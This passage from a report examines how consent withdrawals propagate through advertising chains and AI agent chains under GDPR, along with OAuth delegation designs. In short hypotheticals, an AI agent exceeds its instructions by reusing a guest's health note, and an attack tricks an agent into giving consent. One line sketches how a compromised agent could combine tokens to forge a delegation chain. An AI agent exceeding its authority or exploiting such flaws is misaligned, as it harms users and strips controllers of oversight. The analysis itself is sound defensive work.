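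The consent records were more often correct. When they were wrong, it was usually because the site had not updated them. Among the more unusual failures, the software site SourceForge showed no banner and stored a "no" when the researchers arrived, then changed it to a "yes" when they withdrew consent. On two British local news sites, one script kept sending the old "yes" while others on the same page sent the new "no".

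#### Third parties that never heard

The largest number in the table is for messages to third parties. Of the 101 sites that failed to inform at least one third party, 45 informed none of those the crawler had detected, and another 35 failed to inform at least three quarters of them. Criteo and Google's advertising service DoubleClick were among the companies most often left uninformed.

At least 114 of the 136 sites had a correct consent string after withdrawal, but no more than 35 had passed the withdrawal on to every third party that the crawler had seen receive the original consent. An inspector who checked only the record on the visitor's device would therefore miss most of these failures.

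Kancherla and colleagues also point out that a company that receives only the "yes" could later present it to a supervisory authority as evidence of consent, even though the visitor had withdrawn consent. The company may not know that its evidence is out of date. For the same reason, a hotel cannot show that it still has permission to store the note about diabetes just by producing the travel agency's message that granted it.

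The figure of 101 needs some care, because "not informed" covers several different situations:

- The page may have stopped contacting the third party after the withdrawal. That company would receive no new data from the page, but would still have the old data and no reason to delete them.
- The website's server may have informed the third party's server directly. This exchange would not pass through the browser, so the crawler could not record it. The researchers acknowledge that this may have produced some false positives.
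- The third party may have learned of the change through an event listener, which the researchers could not follow either.
- The page may have continued to contact the third party without mentioning the withdrawal.

The last situation is the most serious, and there is evidence that it was common. On 68 of the 101 sites, third parties that had not been told of the withdrawal set cookies in their responses to the browser. The researchers conclude that these companies were still processing the visitor's data. A more cautious estimate is therefore that withdrawal failed to have its intended effect on 68 of the 136 sites, or half.

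The researchers call all these findings potential violations because no court or authority has examined them. They also note that data protection authorities have not specified how a website should inform third parties, and the Proximus ruling does not specify this either. Of the 251 sites in the second group that allowed withdrawal, 52.6% showed no possible violation in their consent records or their communication with third parties. However, many of these were OneTrust sites, which seldom put the visitor's choices in web requests, so the crawler had little to check.

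#### Event listeners

A third party's script can detect a withdrawal of consent in two ways. It can check the visitor's current choice with the consent platform repeatedly. If it checks only once, just after the visitor accepts, it will continue to treat the visitor as consenting after a withdrawal. Alternatively, it can register an *event listener*, a piece of code that the platform runs to notify the script whenever the visitor's choice changes.

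Third parties had installed event listeners on only 43 of the 163 sites that offered the framework's standard function. Kancherla and colleagues write that the framework allows listeners but does not standardise them, so platforms have built their own versions and advertising companies must adapt to each. They recommend that IAB Europe set a standard, and that regulators state whether sending the consent string in ordinary web requests is an acceptable way to inform third parties.

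Listeners would solve only part of the problem. They work only while the page is open and only for companies with a script on it. An advertiser that received the visitor's data through an auction may have no script there, and would then depend on another company to forward the withdrawal. Even after a listener delivers the withdrawal, the third party still has to stop using the data and delete what it has stored.

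### Opt-out signals in the United States

California's privacy law generally allows companies to sell or share personal data until the person opts out. An opt-out raises the same problem as a withdrawal of consent, because other companies may already have the data. A site can record the opt-out in a coded signal and pass it to its advertising partners, much as European sites pass on a consent string.

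Kancherla and colleagues report in their review of earlier research that Aziz and Wilson tested an industry framework for such signals in 2024 and found that websites did not honour them. Also in 2024, Du and colleagues found mismatches in mobile apps between users' withdrawal choices and the data that third parties collected. Both studies suggest that the problem is not limited to European cookie banners. However, they are two years old, and the review gives no failure rates to compare with the European ones.

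California's rules provide three acceptable wordings for the opt-out link, so researchers can use a program to look for them. In the European study, a person had to search each site by hand for links with names such as "EU Privacy" or "How do I control cookies and how my data is used?". Standard wording would make it easier to repeat the measurement every year on thousands of sites, and would also help visitors.

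### Beyond the reach of questionnaires and crawlers

A questionnaire can cover internal matters such as backups and staff training, but the answers depend on what the respondent knows and will admit. Some authorities asked for documents to check them, though even a good written procedure does not show that staff follow it. The EDPB implicitly recognises this by recommending that controllers verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. Some controllers already test their staff with fake requests, which is better evidence of what staff do than a policy document.

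A crawler does not rely on anyone's honesty, but it records only what passes through the browser. Once a company has copied a visitor's data to its own servers, a crawler cannot detect whether the company deletes the data, sells them or uses them to train an algorithm. It also misses any notices of withdrawal and further data that servers send each other. There is no simple way to correct for these gaps, because missing the notices makes websites look worse than they are, while missing the transfers makes them look better.

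The crawl also covered only popular websites, at one time more than two years ago. Less popular sites may behave differently, and consent platforms may have changed their software since. One researcher classified the interfaces twice, three months apart, with help from a legal scholar on the categories. Repeating the classification is a reasonable check on consistency, but it is not the same as having two people classify the interfaces independently.

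### How the picture differs from that of the fines

Sanctions for ignoring a withdrawal of consent are much rarer than potential violations. CNIL issued 21 sanctions over cookies and trackers in 2025, not all of which involved a withdrawal, whereas the crawl found leftover cookies on 69 of 120 popular sites. The two figures cover different countries and periods, and the crawl's potential violations are not proven, but these differences do not easily explain so large a gap. The gap supports the earlier conclusion that the small number of fines reflects poor detection more than good compliance.

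The crawl also suggests that some of the fault may lie with websites. Criteo, which CNIL fined partly for using data after users withdrew consent, was among the third parties that websites most often failed to inform of withdrawals. Both failures can occur in the same chain, and each needs its own fix, because an advertising company can act only on withdrawals it is told about and a website cannot make its partners delete data. Fines on well-known advertising companies may therefore leave much of the problem unsolved unless authorities also check what websites and their consent platforms send.

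The EDPB's rating of "average" is consistent with the crawl's worse results, because a controller could handle written requests well and withdrawals of consent on its website badly. The EDPB mostly heard from public bodies and large companies about written requests, which typically reach a named person with a legal deadline. On a website, a user withdraws consent in a few clicks, and software has to pass the withdrawal to dozens of companies within seconds.

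Of these sources, only investigations that end in fines show in detail what companies do with data internally. For example, a questionnaire would probably not have revealed that Mobius held a copy of Deezer's user data, and a crawler could not have found it.

None of these methods has measured how often a deletion instruction reaches a sub-processor and what then happens to the data. The Danish audit came closest, but it did not test deletion. A controller could test it by extending the fake requests that some already use to train staff. A hotel might create a fake guest record with a medical note, withdraw the guest's consent, and use its audit rights to look for the note at its software supplier and at the company that hosts the software. If a supervisory authority ran the same test on a random sample of controllers, it would get a failure rate for processor chains, which neither the fines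 nor the surveys provide.

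## How data protection law applies to chains of AI agents

Only people and organisations can be controllers or processors, and an AI agent is one of the means they use. Spain's supervisory authority, the AEPD, takes this view in its guide *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces a law closely modelled on the GDPR, agrees in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agents. According to Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026), the ICO wrote that an agent's independence does not remove the responsibility of the organisation behind it. The analysis of the Lisbon trip therefore depends on the role of each company that runs an agent.

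Neither text is binding. The AEPD calls its guide an introductory study, and Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO's report is explicitly not guidance.

### The argument that the existing rules are enough

To work out a company's role, the AEPD asks what the company's relationship with the controller would be without agents. If an organisation replaces the employee who books its travel with an agent that queries the same services, the processing of personal data stays the same. On this reasoning, a chain of agents is an ordinary chain of companies that have automated some of their work, and Article 28 of the GDPR already regulates it.

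Article 28 can cover a whole chain only if three things are true:

1. One party decides why and how to process the data.
2. Every other operator acts on that party's instructions.
3. That party can authorize each sub-processor before it receives any data.

#### Who decides

The user decides to go to Lisbon and to mention their diabetes, but this almost certainly does not give them a controller's duties. Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts people who process data for purely personal or household activities, and booking one's own holiday should qualify. AEPD leaves household use out of its guide, noting only that it may also raise compliance questions.

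The exemption does not protect the companies involved, because under recital 18 the GDPR still applies to those that provide the means for household processing. An earlier consultation, the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, states that a developer that offers its own model to consumers, for instance as a chatbot, is a controller for much of the processing. The assistant's operator is probably a controller too, since it decides how long to keep conversations and whether to train models on them.

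If the trip were for business, the employer would be the controller, and the AEPD would treat a company that runs the whole agent service for the employer as a processor. The employer would then have a processing agreement, a right to audits and a say over sub-processors, none of which a private user of the same software has.

The travel agency and the hotel also decide for themselves what to do with the booking data. They were separate controllers in the EDPB's example, and exchanging the data through agents does not change that. At least three companies in the private trip are therefore controllers, so the first condition is not met.

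Even when only one party decides why data is processed, it may define the purpose too vaguely. The ICO lists this among the new risks of agents, because organisations may set broad purposes to allow for open-ended tasks. A user who says "look after my travel" rather than "book three nights in Lisbon" has not given a specific purpose. Similarly vague purposes led the EDPS to treat Microsoft as a controller for some of the European Commission's data.

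#### Who only follows instructions

The assistant's operator may rent its AI model from another company, which then receives the conversation, including the note about diabetes. Regulators disagree about that company's role. The AEPD would normally call it a processor, like any outside service that stores, translates or analyses personal data for a controller.

The ICO looks at who has "genuine, real-life influence and control", whatever the terms of the contract. A closed model is one whose inner workings the developer does not release, so customers often cannot find out enough about it to control how it processes data. In its consultation, the ICO therefore considers the developer and the customer more likely to be joint controllers.

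Whether a supplier is a processor or a joint controller matters when a user withdraws consent, because the assistant's operator can order a processor, but not a joint controller, to delete the note. The ICO is right that a customer cannot give meaningful instructions about processing it does not understand. But the EDPS accepted in the Microsoft case that a processor may know more than its customer, so the customer's lack of expertise alone should not make a supplier a controller.

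Both regulators agree that being a processor does not by itself allow a supplier to use the data for its own purposes. In one of the ICO's scenarios, a processor may train later versions of its model on a customer's data only if the customer agrees to share the data with it as a separate controller. Mobius had no such agreement with Deezer.

An agent may also exceed its instructions without anyone intending it. Suppose the hotel's software supplier runs an agent that assigns rooms, and the agent uses the note about diabetes to offer the guest a visit to a clinic. Under Article 28(10), a processor that determines the purposes of processing is treated as a controller. Arguing that it determined nothing, because no employee chose this use, probably wouldn't help the supplier much. It would still have processed data without instructions, and CNIL held Mobius responsible even though the company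 blamed three employees.

#### Authorization before the data arrive

An agent can choose its helpers while it works. For example, the supplier's agent may receive a special request in German and look for an online service to translate it into Portuguese. If the request contains personal data, the translation service becomes a sub-processor, and the supplier needs the hotel's written authorization before sending it the request.

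A general authorization does not solve the problem, because the supplier must still tell the hotel about each new processor early enough for the hotel to object, and the agent chooses one in seconds. The supplier must also have a contract with the translation service. An agent could accept standard terms online, because Article 28(9) allows electronic contracts, but somebody still has to check whether the service offers sufficient guarantees.

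The supplier can comply by getting the hotel to approve a list of translation services in advance and restricting the agent to that list. The AEPD recommends catalogues of permitted services and advises against letting agents delegate privileges to one another outside predefined and authorized flows. This makes the third condition achievable but leaves the agent somewhat less flexible. An agent that uses a service outside the list causes the same violation that the AEPD fined Marina Salud and the Spanish parcel firm FPL for.

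The supplier could also avoid the problem by sending less data. If the agent asks only for a translation of "refrigerator in the room", and nothing links the request to a guest, the translation service has no role under data protection law.

The table shows the roles that the companies would probably have in the private trip.

| Company | Probable role | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the assistant | Controller | Processor, if an employer provides the assistant for business travel |
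| Supplier of the assistant's AI model | Processor, or joint controller on the ICO's view | Controller for any training it does for its own purposes |
| Travel agency | Controller | Processor, if it arranges travel for an employer that has outsourced the task |
| Hotel | Controller | Joint controller with the agency, if they run a common platform |
| Hotel's software supplier | Processor | Controller for any use of guests' data for its own purposes |
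| Translation service | Sub-processor | No role, if it receives no personal data |

The existing rules therefore apply to every company in the chain, but Article 28 governs only some of the relationships between them. It works best for an organisation that uses agents with a fixed list of suppliers. In the private trip example, the note about diabetes passes between independent controllers before it reaches a processor chain, so the cases involving Criteo's partners and the Proximus directories are closer precedents than the one involving Vodafone's agencies.

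### Whether an agent can consent for its user

The hotel's booking form may include a box that allows the hotel to share guests' details with "wellness partners". The assistant can tick this box, but it is doubtful that the tick would count as the user's consent.

The GDPR has no rule on consent given through software. Recital 32 provides a reasonable basis for allowing it, because it accepts "choosing technical settings" as a way to consent, so a person can make a choice in advance and let a program transmit it. If a user with diabetes tells an assistant to inform a hotel of the condition so that the hotel will provide a refrigerator, the user has made the decision and the assistant only delivers it. An agent can also read every privacy notice in full, which few people do.

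The argument against treating the agent's acceptance as the user's consent is that consent must be specific and informed. The user has never heard of the wellness partners and has expressed no wish about them. An instruction to "accept whatever is necessary to get the room" doesn't solve this, because the user doesn't know what they would be agreeing to. Even if the agent processed the privacy notice, the law requires the user to be informed. For health data, consent must also be explicit, so it cannot be inferred from an old conversation.

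Whether an assistant can pass on a user's consent probably depends on how much the user decided beforehand. An instruction could meet the requirements if it names the data and the purpose and limits the recipients to hotels the user books. The Proximus ruling suggests that the user need not know every hotel by name. But if the assistant chooses the purpose itself, the user has made no decision for it to pass on.

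AEPD does not rule out consent through an agent, but it warns that an agent might consent or enter into contracts on a user's behalf by mistake, because of an attack, or in exchange for access to a news service. It accepts new relationships between users and other companies only if users are not mistaken about whom they are dealing with and agents cannot give consent automatically "without some kind of control". It does not define that control, but its other recommendations suggest that it might include asking for the user's express action before data go to a third party, and letting people set permissions by type of data, type of processing and recipient.

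Asking the user every time would protect them only if they read the questions. An assistant that interrupts a booking fifteen times may get the same careless clicks as a cookie banner. Asking for permission by category would reduce the interruptions, although consent to a broad category may again not be specific enough.

The hotel must also be able to prove that the user consented (Article 7(1)). A tick from an agent may look identical to a tick from a person, so the hotel may not realise that it needs better evidence. A record of the user's actual instruction would help.

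Refusing or withdrawing consent through an agent is much less risky than giving it, because the requirements that consent be specific and informed protect people from agreeing too easily. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it, so if the hotel accepts consent through the assistant, it would have trouble justifying a rule that the user must withdraw by letter.

### Authority to appoint other agents

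Data protection law does not settle whether the assistant may book a room or engage others to help. In the United States and other common-law countries, these questions fall under agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. An agent in this legal sense must be a person or an organisation. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

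Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint a sub-agent only with authority from the principal. The principal can grant this authority expressly, or it can follow from circumstances such as the nature of the task. An agent that appoints a sub-agent is responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct. If the principal instead authorizes the agent to find somebody who will work for the principal directly, the agent must choose with care but is not responsible for everything that person does.

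A travel agency that books for the user would normally have implied authority to use a payment company, because it has to collect the money. The agency's responsibility for a sub-agent resembles a processor's liability for its sub-processors under Article 28(4). But a processor cannot rely on implied authority, since Article 28(2) requires written authorization. A company may be allowed to use a sub-agent under agency law and still break data protection law by sending it personal data.

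It is less clear who is responsible when the assistant picks a bad travel agency. If the assistant is the user's tool, the user has in effect hired the agency directly, and the assistant's operator has appointed nobody. The operator could then avoid the responsibility that a human agent would have for a sub-agent, unless its contract with the user or another area of law makes it responsible. Treating software as a tool keeps the law simple but may leave the user to bear the consequences of the assistant's choice.

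### Whether the user's permission binds the service

A user can permit an agent to act for them, but the agent may need to access a website whose owner objects. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is about this conflict. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

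Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize such agents. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of concealing the agent and violating the store's Conditions of Use. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law.

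In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. According to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*, she wrote that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, access required permission from both the user and Amazon.

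#### The appeal

On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. It concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA, because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

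The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation that had urged the court to reject Amazon's interpretation, published a statement on the ruling, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for agents' access to their systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon, arguing that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant and had left unclear when an operator is responsible for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

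The association's complaint has some merit, since the assistant cannot navigate Amazon's site without instructions from Perplexity's servers. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman predicts that courts will look more closely at what the providers of such software do. A provider that does enough could become the legally relevant actor, but nobody yet knows how much is enough. On 10 September, the appeals court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

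#### What the ruling left open

The ruling covers only the meaning of "access" in the two computer-access laws, based on the evidence before the court at an early stage of the case. The court did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and a footnote confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that those terms apply to users who deploy an agent, and that Amazon suspended some customers' accounts before reversing its decision. The legal risk may therefore fall on the user who gave the agent permission.

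Amazon has since relied more on contract law. On 21 September 2026, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It had also begun blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use these details without seeing them. An Amazon spokesperson argued that agents should respect a business's decision not to take part, as online travel agencies do with airlines.

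For the Lisbon trip, this means the user's permission does not require a hotel to give the assistant access. The hotel can prohibit agents in its terms and try to block them. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting US computer access laws, so a European court might reason differently.

The ruling also does not settle who is responsible for personal data. If an assistant sent a screenshot showing the note about diabetes to its operator's servers, the operator would be processing health data, even if the user was the one who accessed the hotel's website. Under the GDPR, the operator's role would depend on who decided what to do with the screenshot.

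### How agent chains differ from processor chains

The record of processor chains is a better guide to some parts of an agent chain than to others. Several differences make it harder to carry a user's limits through a chain of agents:

- **The members change.** A hotel can keep a list of its software suppliers and update it occasionally. An agent may use different services for every booking, so yesterday's list may not show who received today's data.
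- **The behaviour changes.** AEPD warns that the same input can lead an agent to take different actions at different times. An audit before deployment therefore reveals less than it would with ordinary software.
- **Agents create more copies.** Their memories and logs may contain data about users, customers and even people whose data the company had no reason to process. A company has to search these too when somebody withdraws consent.
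- **The user has little power.** Unlike McDonald's, a private user has no audit rights over the companies behind an agent, and usually no means of inspecting them.

Other differences could make agents better than processors at respecting limits. Software can check a permission before each action and stop if it has expired, whereas a processing agreement only gives people a reason to comply. Software can also record every service it contacts and the data it sends. The AEPD recommends such records, which would help an operator compile the list of processors and sub-processors that the EDPB expects every controller to have.

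AEPD also suggests using agents to monitor suppliers' contracts and terms of service, which could make supervision cheaper for a small hotel. Such monitoring would have helped with missing or outdated agreements, such as the lapsed clauses at the Croatian telephone company, but it would not have uncovered a breach of a clear contract, such as Mobius's second copy of Deezer's data.

Finally, agents can ask narrower questions. AEPD suggests that an agent checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list ask the organiser about that person instead of downloading the whole list. The assistant could likewise ask the hotel for a refrigerator without mentioning diabetes, so the hotel would have no health data to protect or delete.

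The ICO found that an agent's design affects how data protection law applies and how easily people can exercise their rights, so these advantages depend on operators' design choices.

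## Technical designs for passing authorization between agents

Most designs for limiting what agents can do build on the OAuth 2.0 standard. Suppose the assistant in the Lisbon trip wants to read the user's calendar to find free dates:

1. The assistant sends the user to the calendar company's *authorization server*, which issues tokens.
2. The user logs in there and approves a request to read events but not change them.
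3. The server sends the assistant an access token with that scope and an expiry time.
4. The assistant attaches the token to each request, and the calendar service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the request.

The assistant never sees the user's password.

The difficulty starts when the assistant needs the travel agent to check the dates. The assistant could pass on its own token, but it could not narrow the token's permissions first, because editing a signed token invalidates the signature. The travel agent would therefore get all of the assistant's access, as *CAPMAS* (2026), a research paper on delegation between agents, points out. With an ordinary token, the calendar service would not detect that a different agent was using it. The travel agent could instead ask the user for its own token, but then the user would have to approve every agent in the chain,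 including ones they have never heard of. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) concludes that OAuth handles one hop well but has no way to chain several.

A scope also covers only what the holder may do at a particular service. Zhou and Zhang (2026) stress in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to someone else, so each transfer needs its own decision.

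A few parts of the proposals for chains are finished standards, but most are *Internet-Drafts*, working documents that people submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. A draft lapses after six months unless its author updates it, and the ones in this section are individual submissions without IETF endorsement. In one such draft, *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, Sweeney (2026) puts the number of drafts on agent identity or delegation at several dozen. In June 2026 the IETF's OAuth group added agents acting for users to its charter. Another group was discussing whether to adopt *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026), a general framework that leaves the details of delegation to OAuth. The remaining designs are research papers, some with prototypes.

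### Acting as the user or on the user's behalf

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an IETF standard, defines how an agent can exchange the token it has for one it can use with the next service. The agent sends its token to the authorization server and can specify that service and the scope it needs. If the server approves the request, it issues a new token, which can have a narrower scope than the old one.

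The new token can work in two ways. With *impersonation*, it identifies only the user, so the hotel cannot tell the agent from the guest. With *delegation*, it carries two identities: the user as the subject ("sub") and the agent as the actor ("act"). If the travel agent passes the task to the hotel agent, the server can nest the earlier actors inside the current one. In simplified form, the hotel agent's token would then contain:

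```
"sub": "user",
"act": { "sub": "hotel agent",
         "act": { "sub": "travel agent",
                  "act": { "sub": "assistant" } } }
```

This looks like the list of sub-processors that the EDPB expects every controller to have, but it is much weaker:

- The authorization server decides whether to include the actors at all.
- Under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only". A service must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request, so it could not refuse one because an untrustworthy agent had handled it earlier.
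- The list names the agents but not the limits that applied to each. The server also compiles it alone, without a signature from the agent that delegated, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, object.
- An exchange is a one-time event. Cancelling the old token does not cancel the new one unless the developers add that feature themselves.

Sweeney describes a further weakness, made public on an OAuth mailing list in February 2026. A compromised agent can submit a user's token from one delegation together with an agent's token from another. The server may then sign a token for a delegation chain that never existed.

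A related IETF document, approved for publication in 2026, covers exchanges between organisations, where the hotel's authorization server has to accept a statement from the travel agency's server. According to Sweeney, it preserves the user's identity across each hop but does not restrict what each agent may do. Different kinds of token also lack a consistent way to represent actors, a problem McGuinness (2026) set out to fix in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*.

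### Tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen

Token exchange requires a request to the authorization server at every hop. A *macaroon*, a type of token introduced in 2014, lets the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone.

The issuer has a secret key *K* and computes a code from the key and the token's identifier, using a function called HMAC that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone who adds a restriction computes a new code from the previous code and the text of the restriction:

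*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, first restriction)

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, second restriction)

The holder passes on all the restrictions but only the latest code. To remove the second restriction, the recipient would need *s*₁, which it never received and cannot work out from *s*₂. The service that checks the token has *K*, so it can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the code it received.

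In an example from *CAPMAS*, an orchestrating agent restricts its macaroon to a company's "Projects" data and gives the restricted token to a manager agent. The manager agent adds a read-only restriction before passing the token to a database agent, which can then only read project data.

Macaroons suit a single company better than a chain of independent companies. A service needs the secret key *K* to check a token and could use it to forge one, so a travel agency would have to trust every hotel with *K*. *Biscuit*, a later format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to create one.

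Several drafts from 2026 adapt this idea to OAuth. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) describes tokens that list the tools an agent may use and the values it may enter. The assistant could permit the travel agent to use a booking tool only with "Lisbon" as the city and a price of up to 150 euros a night. Before the tool runs, a checkpoint verifies every token in the chain back to the original issuer's public key. The agent must also sign its request with a private key that matches the last token, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

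The similar drafts differ mainly in format. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has each client sign a token for the next client's key. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) puts the chain in a header of the web request, and the recipient rejects the whole chain if any link grants broader authority than the one before. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) also limits amounts. A later version, *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), acknowledges the overlap and aims to converge with Niyikiza's draft. Without a common format, a hotel might have to support several to accept bookings from different assistants.

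All these designs guarantee that authority does not grow along the chain, but the original token may still be too broad. *CAPMAS* uses a language model to infer the scope from the user's request. If the model infers too broad a scope, the design will enforce that scope even though the user never wanted it.

### Signed records of each delegation

The *delegation_chain* record that Liu, Zhu and colleagues propose for OAuth would show the limits at each step as well as the agents. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, a research design with working software, builds the record into the token, which grows by one signed block at a time:

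- The first block names the person or system that started the task and sets the scope, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations.
- Each delegation adds a block with the delegating agent, the receiving agent, the narrower scope and a description of the purpose.
- The last agent may add a block with the result and the cost.

The final block is optional, so a complete record of permissions can still lack any record of what happened.

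Sweeney's draft relies on a central *delegation server*, which signs a receipt for every hop. The receipt links the old token to the new one and names the two agents and the permissions passed on. An agent could no longer combine tokens from two different delegations, because no receipt would link them.

A receipt signed by a server shows how permission moved between agents, but anyone relying on it has to trust the server. Sweeney describes another draft, by Nelson, in which the user signs the instruction and an append-only log stores it before the agent acts, so the company that runs the agent cannot rewrite it later. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, suggest combining evidence of the user's consent with a record of later delegations, which would give the hotel both.

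Such signed records would be better evidence than the advertising industry's unsigned consent strings, because a recipient could detect any alteration. But like those strings, they cannot show that the user saw a clear question.

### Limits on recipients, time and depth

An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label, such as "calendar.read". *Rich Authorization Requests*, an IETF standard from 2023, allows structured conditions instead but does not define a vocabulary for agents. Sweeney proposes one. In an example from Sweeney's draft, an agent may list and read files in one folder until a set time, making at most ten requests and receiving no response larger than 10 megabytes.

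The draft also recommends a limit of five delegations in a chain and a lifetime of 15 minutes for each token, with a maximum of one hour. A chain can restrict recipients by naming the next agent and tying the token to that agent's key, so that no other agent can use the token.

Time limits on tokens give weak protection against fast software, because an agent that makes ten requests a second can make 9,000 in 15 minutes. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, therefore favours Parakhin's approach of limiting the number of times a token can be used. Under a time limit, the number of unauthorized operations after a revocation can grow with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime, whereas a limit of *n* uses caps that number at *n*, regardless of speed.

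A limit on uses works well for payments, where each use costs money. It protects the diabetes note less, because one request is enough to copy it. Someone also has to count the uses, which is difficult if an agent can use the same token at several services that do not communicate with each other.

#### How long authority can outlive a revocation

Short token lifetimes protect the user only if agents cannot extend them by delegating. Suppose the user authorizes the assistant at 12:00 and revokes that authorization a moment later. Each agent in a chain of four issues the next token just before its own expires, without checking with the source. The times in the table are rounded up by a few seconds.

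| Token held by | Issued | Expires if each token lasts 15 minutes | Expires if capped at the first token's expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 12:00 | 12:15 | 12:15 |
| Travel agent | 12:15 | 12:30 | 12:15 |
| Hotel agent | 12:30 | 12:45 | No token: the chain has expired |
| Translation agent | 12:45 | 13:00 | No token: the chain has expired |

Without a cap, the last agent can still act almost an hour after the user revokes the authorization. In general, a chain of *n* tokens that each last *L* minutes can stay usable for nearly *n* × *L* minutes after a revocation, so four one-hour tokens would allow almost four hours. With a cap, the limit is *L*, or 15 minutes here, regardless of the number of agents.

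Niyikiza and Hassan both require that a new token expire no later than the old one. The token exchange standard allows the old token's expiry to influence the new one's but does not require it. The drawback of this limit is that a task longer than 15 minutes needs a new token from the source, but this also lets the source refuse once the user has revoked the authorization.

Sweeney instead requires agents to go through the delegation server at every hop. After a revocation, the server must cancel the token within one second and all tokens derived from it within five seconds. That is far better than 15 minutes, if an operator can achieve it, but the design works only while the server is reachable.

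### Asking the user in the middle of a task

Suppose the Lisbon hotel has no refrigerator for the room and wants to rent one from a medical supplier, which asks why the user needs it. The user gave permission to tell the hotel about their diabetes, but not to tell the supplier.

The OpenID Foundation's *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* (CIBA), a 2021 specification, lets an agent ask for the user's approval and continue with other work while it waits. The agent sends a request to the authorization server, which notifies the user on a phone or another registered device. The agent then either checks back periodically, receives a notice that the decision is ready, or receives the decision itself. According to South, the request can include a message explaining the action, which matters if the user gave the original instruction days earlier.

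Sweeney adapts Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) to delegation. The server must ask the user for approval again if an agent wants broader permissions, the grant has expired, a different company now operates the agent, or a security incident prompts a review. It must keep a record of each approval for at least 90 days, which may be too short for travel. Someone who books a June trip in January could arrive after the server has deleted the record that they agreed to share health data.

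Otsuka and colleagues doubt that CIBA can keep up with autonomous agents, which act much faster than people can answer. South shares the concern and suggests letting users set rules in advance and asking them only about unusual or risky actions. The supplier's question would still go to the user because it involves health data and a new recipient, but a request to confirm the hotel's postcode would not.

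Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South also describes, uses a similar approach for purchases. The user signs an *intent mandate*, such as "a hotel in Lisbon for up to 150 euros a night", and then a *cart mandate* for the specific room. If the user has authorized the purchase in advance, the agent can generate the cart mandate itself, provided the room meets the conditions exactly. This works because software can compare a price with a limit. It would be much harder to decide automatically whether permission to "tell the hotel about my condition" also covers telling a medical supplier.

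### Revoking part of a network of delegations

Real delegations may form a network instead of a single chain. The hotel agent might work for the travel agent and also for the organisers of a conference the user is attending at the hotel. If the user's assistant revokes its delegation to the travel agent, the hotel agent should stop working on the trip but keep working for the conference.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a research design, give a precise rule for this. They draw each agent as a point and each delegation as an arrow. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as a user. When someone revokes the delegation *e* in a network *G*, the agents that should lose authority are:

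*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that have such a path, and the backslash means "without". The formula gives the agents that lose authority when *e* disappears because all their paths ran through *e*.

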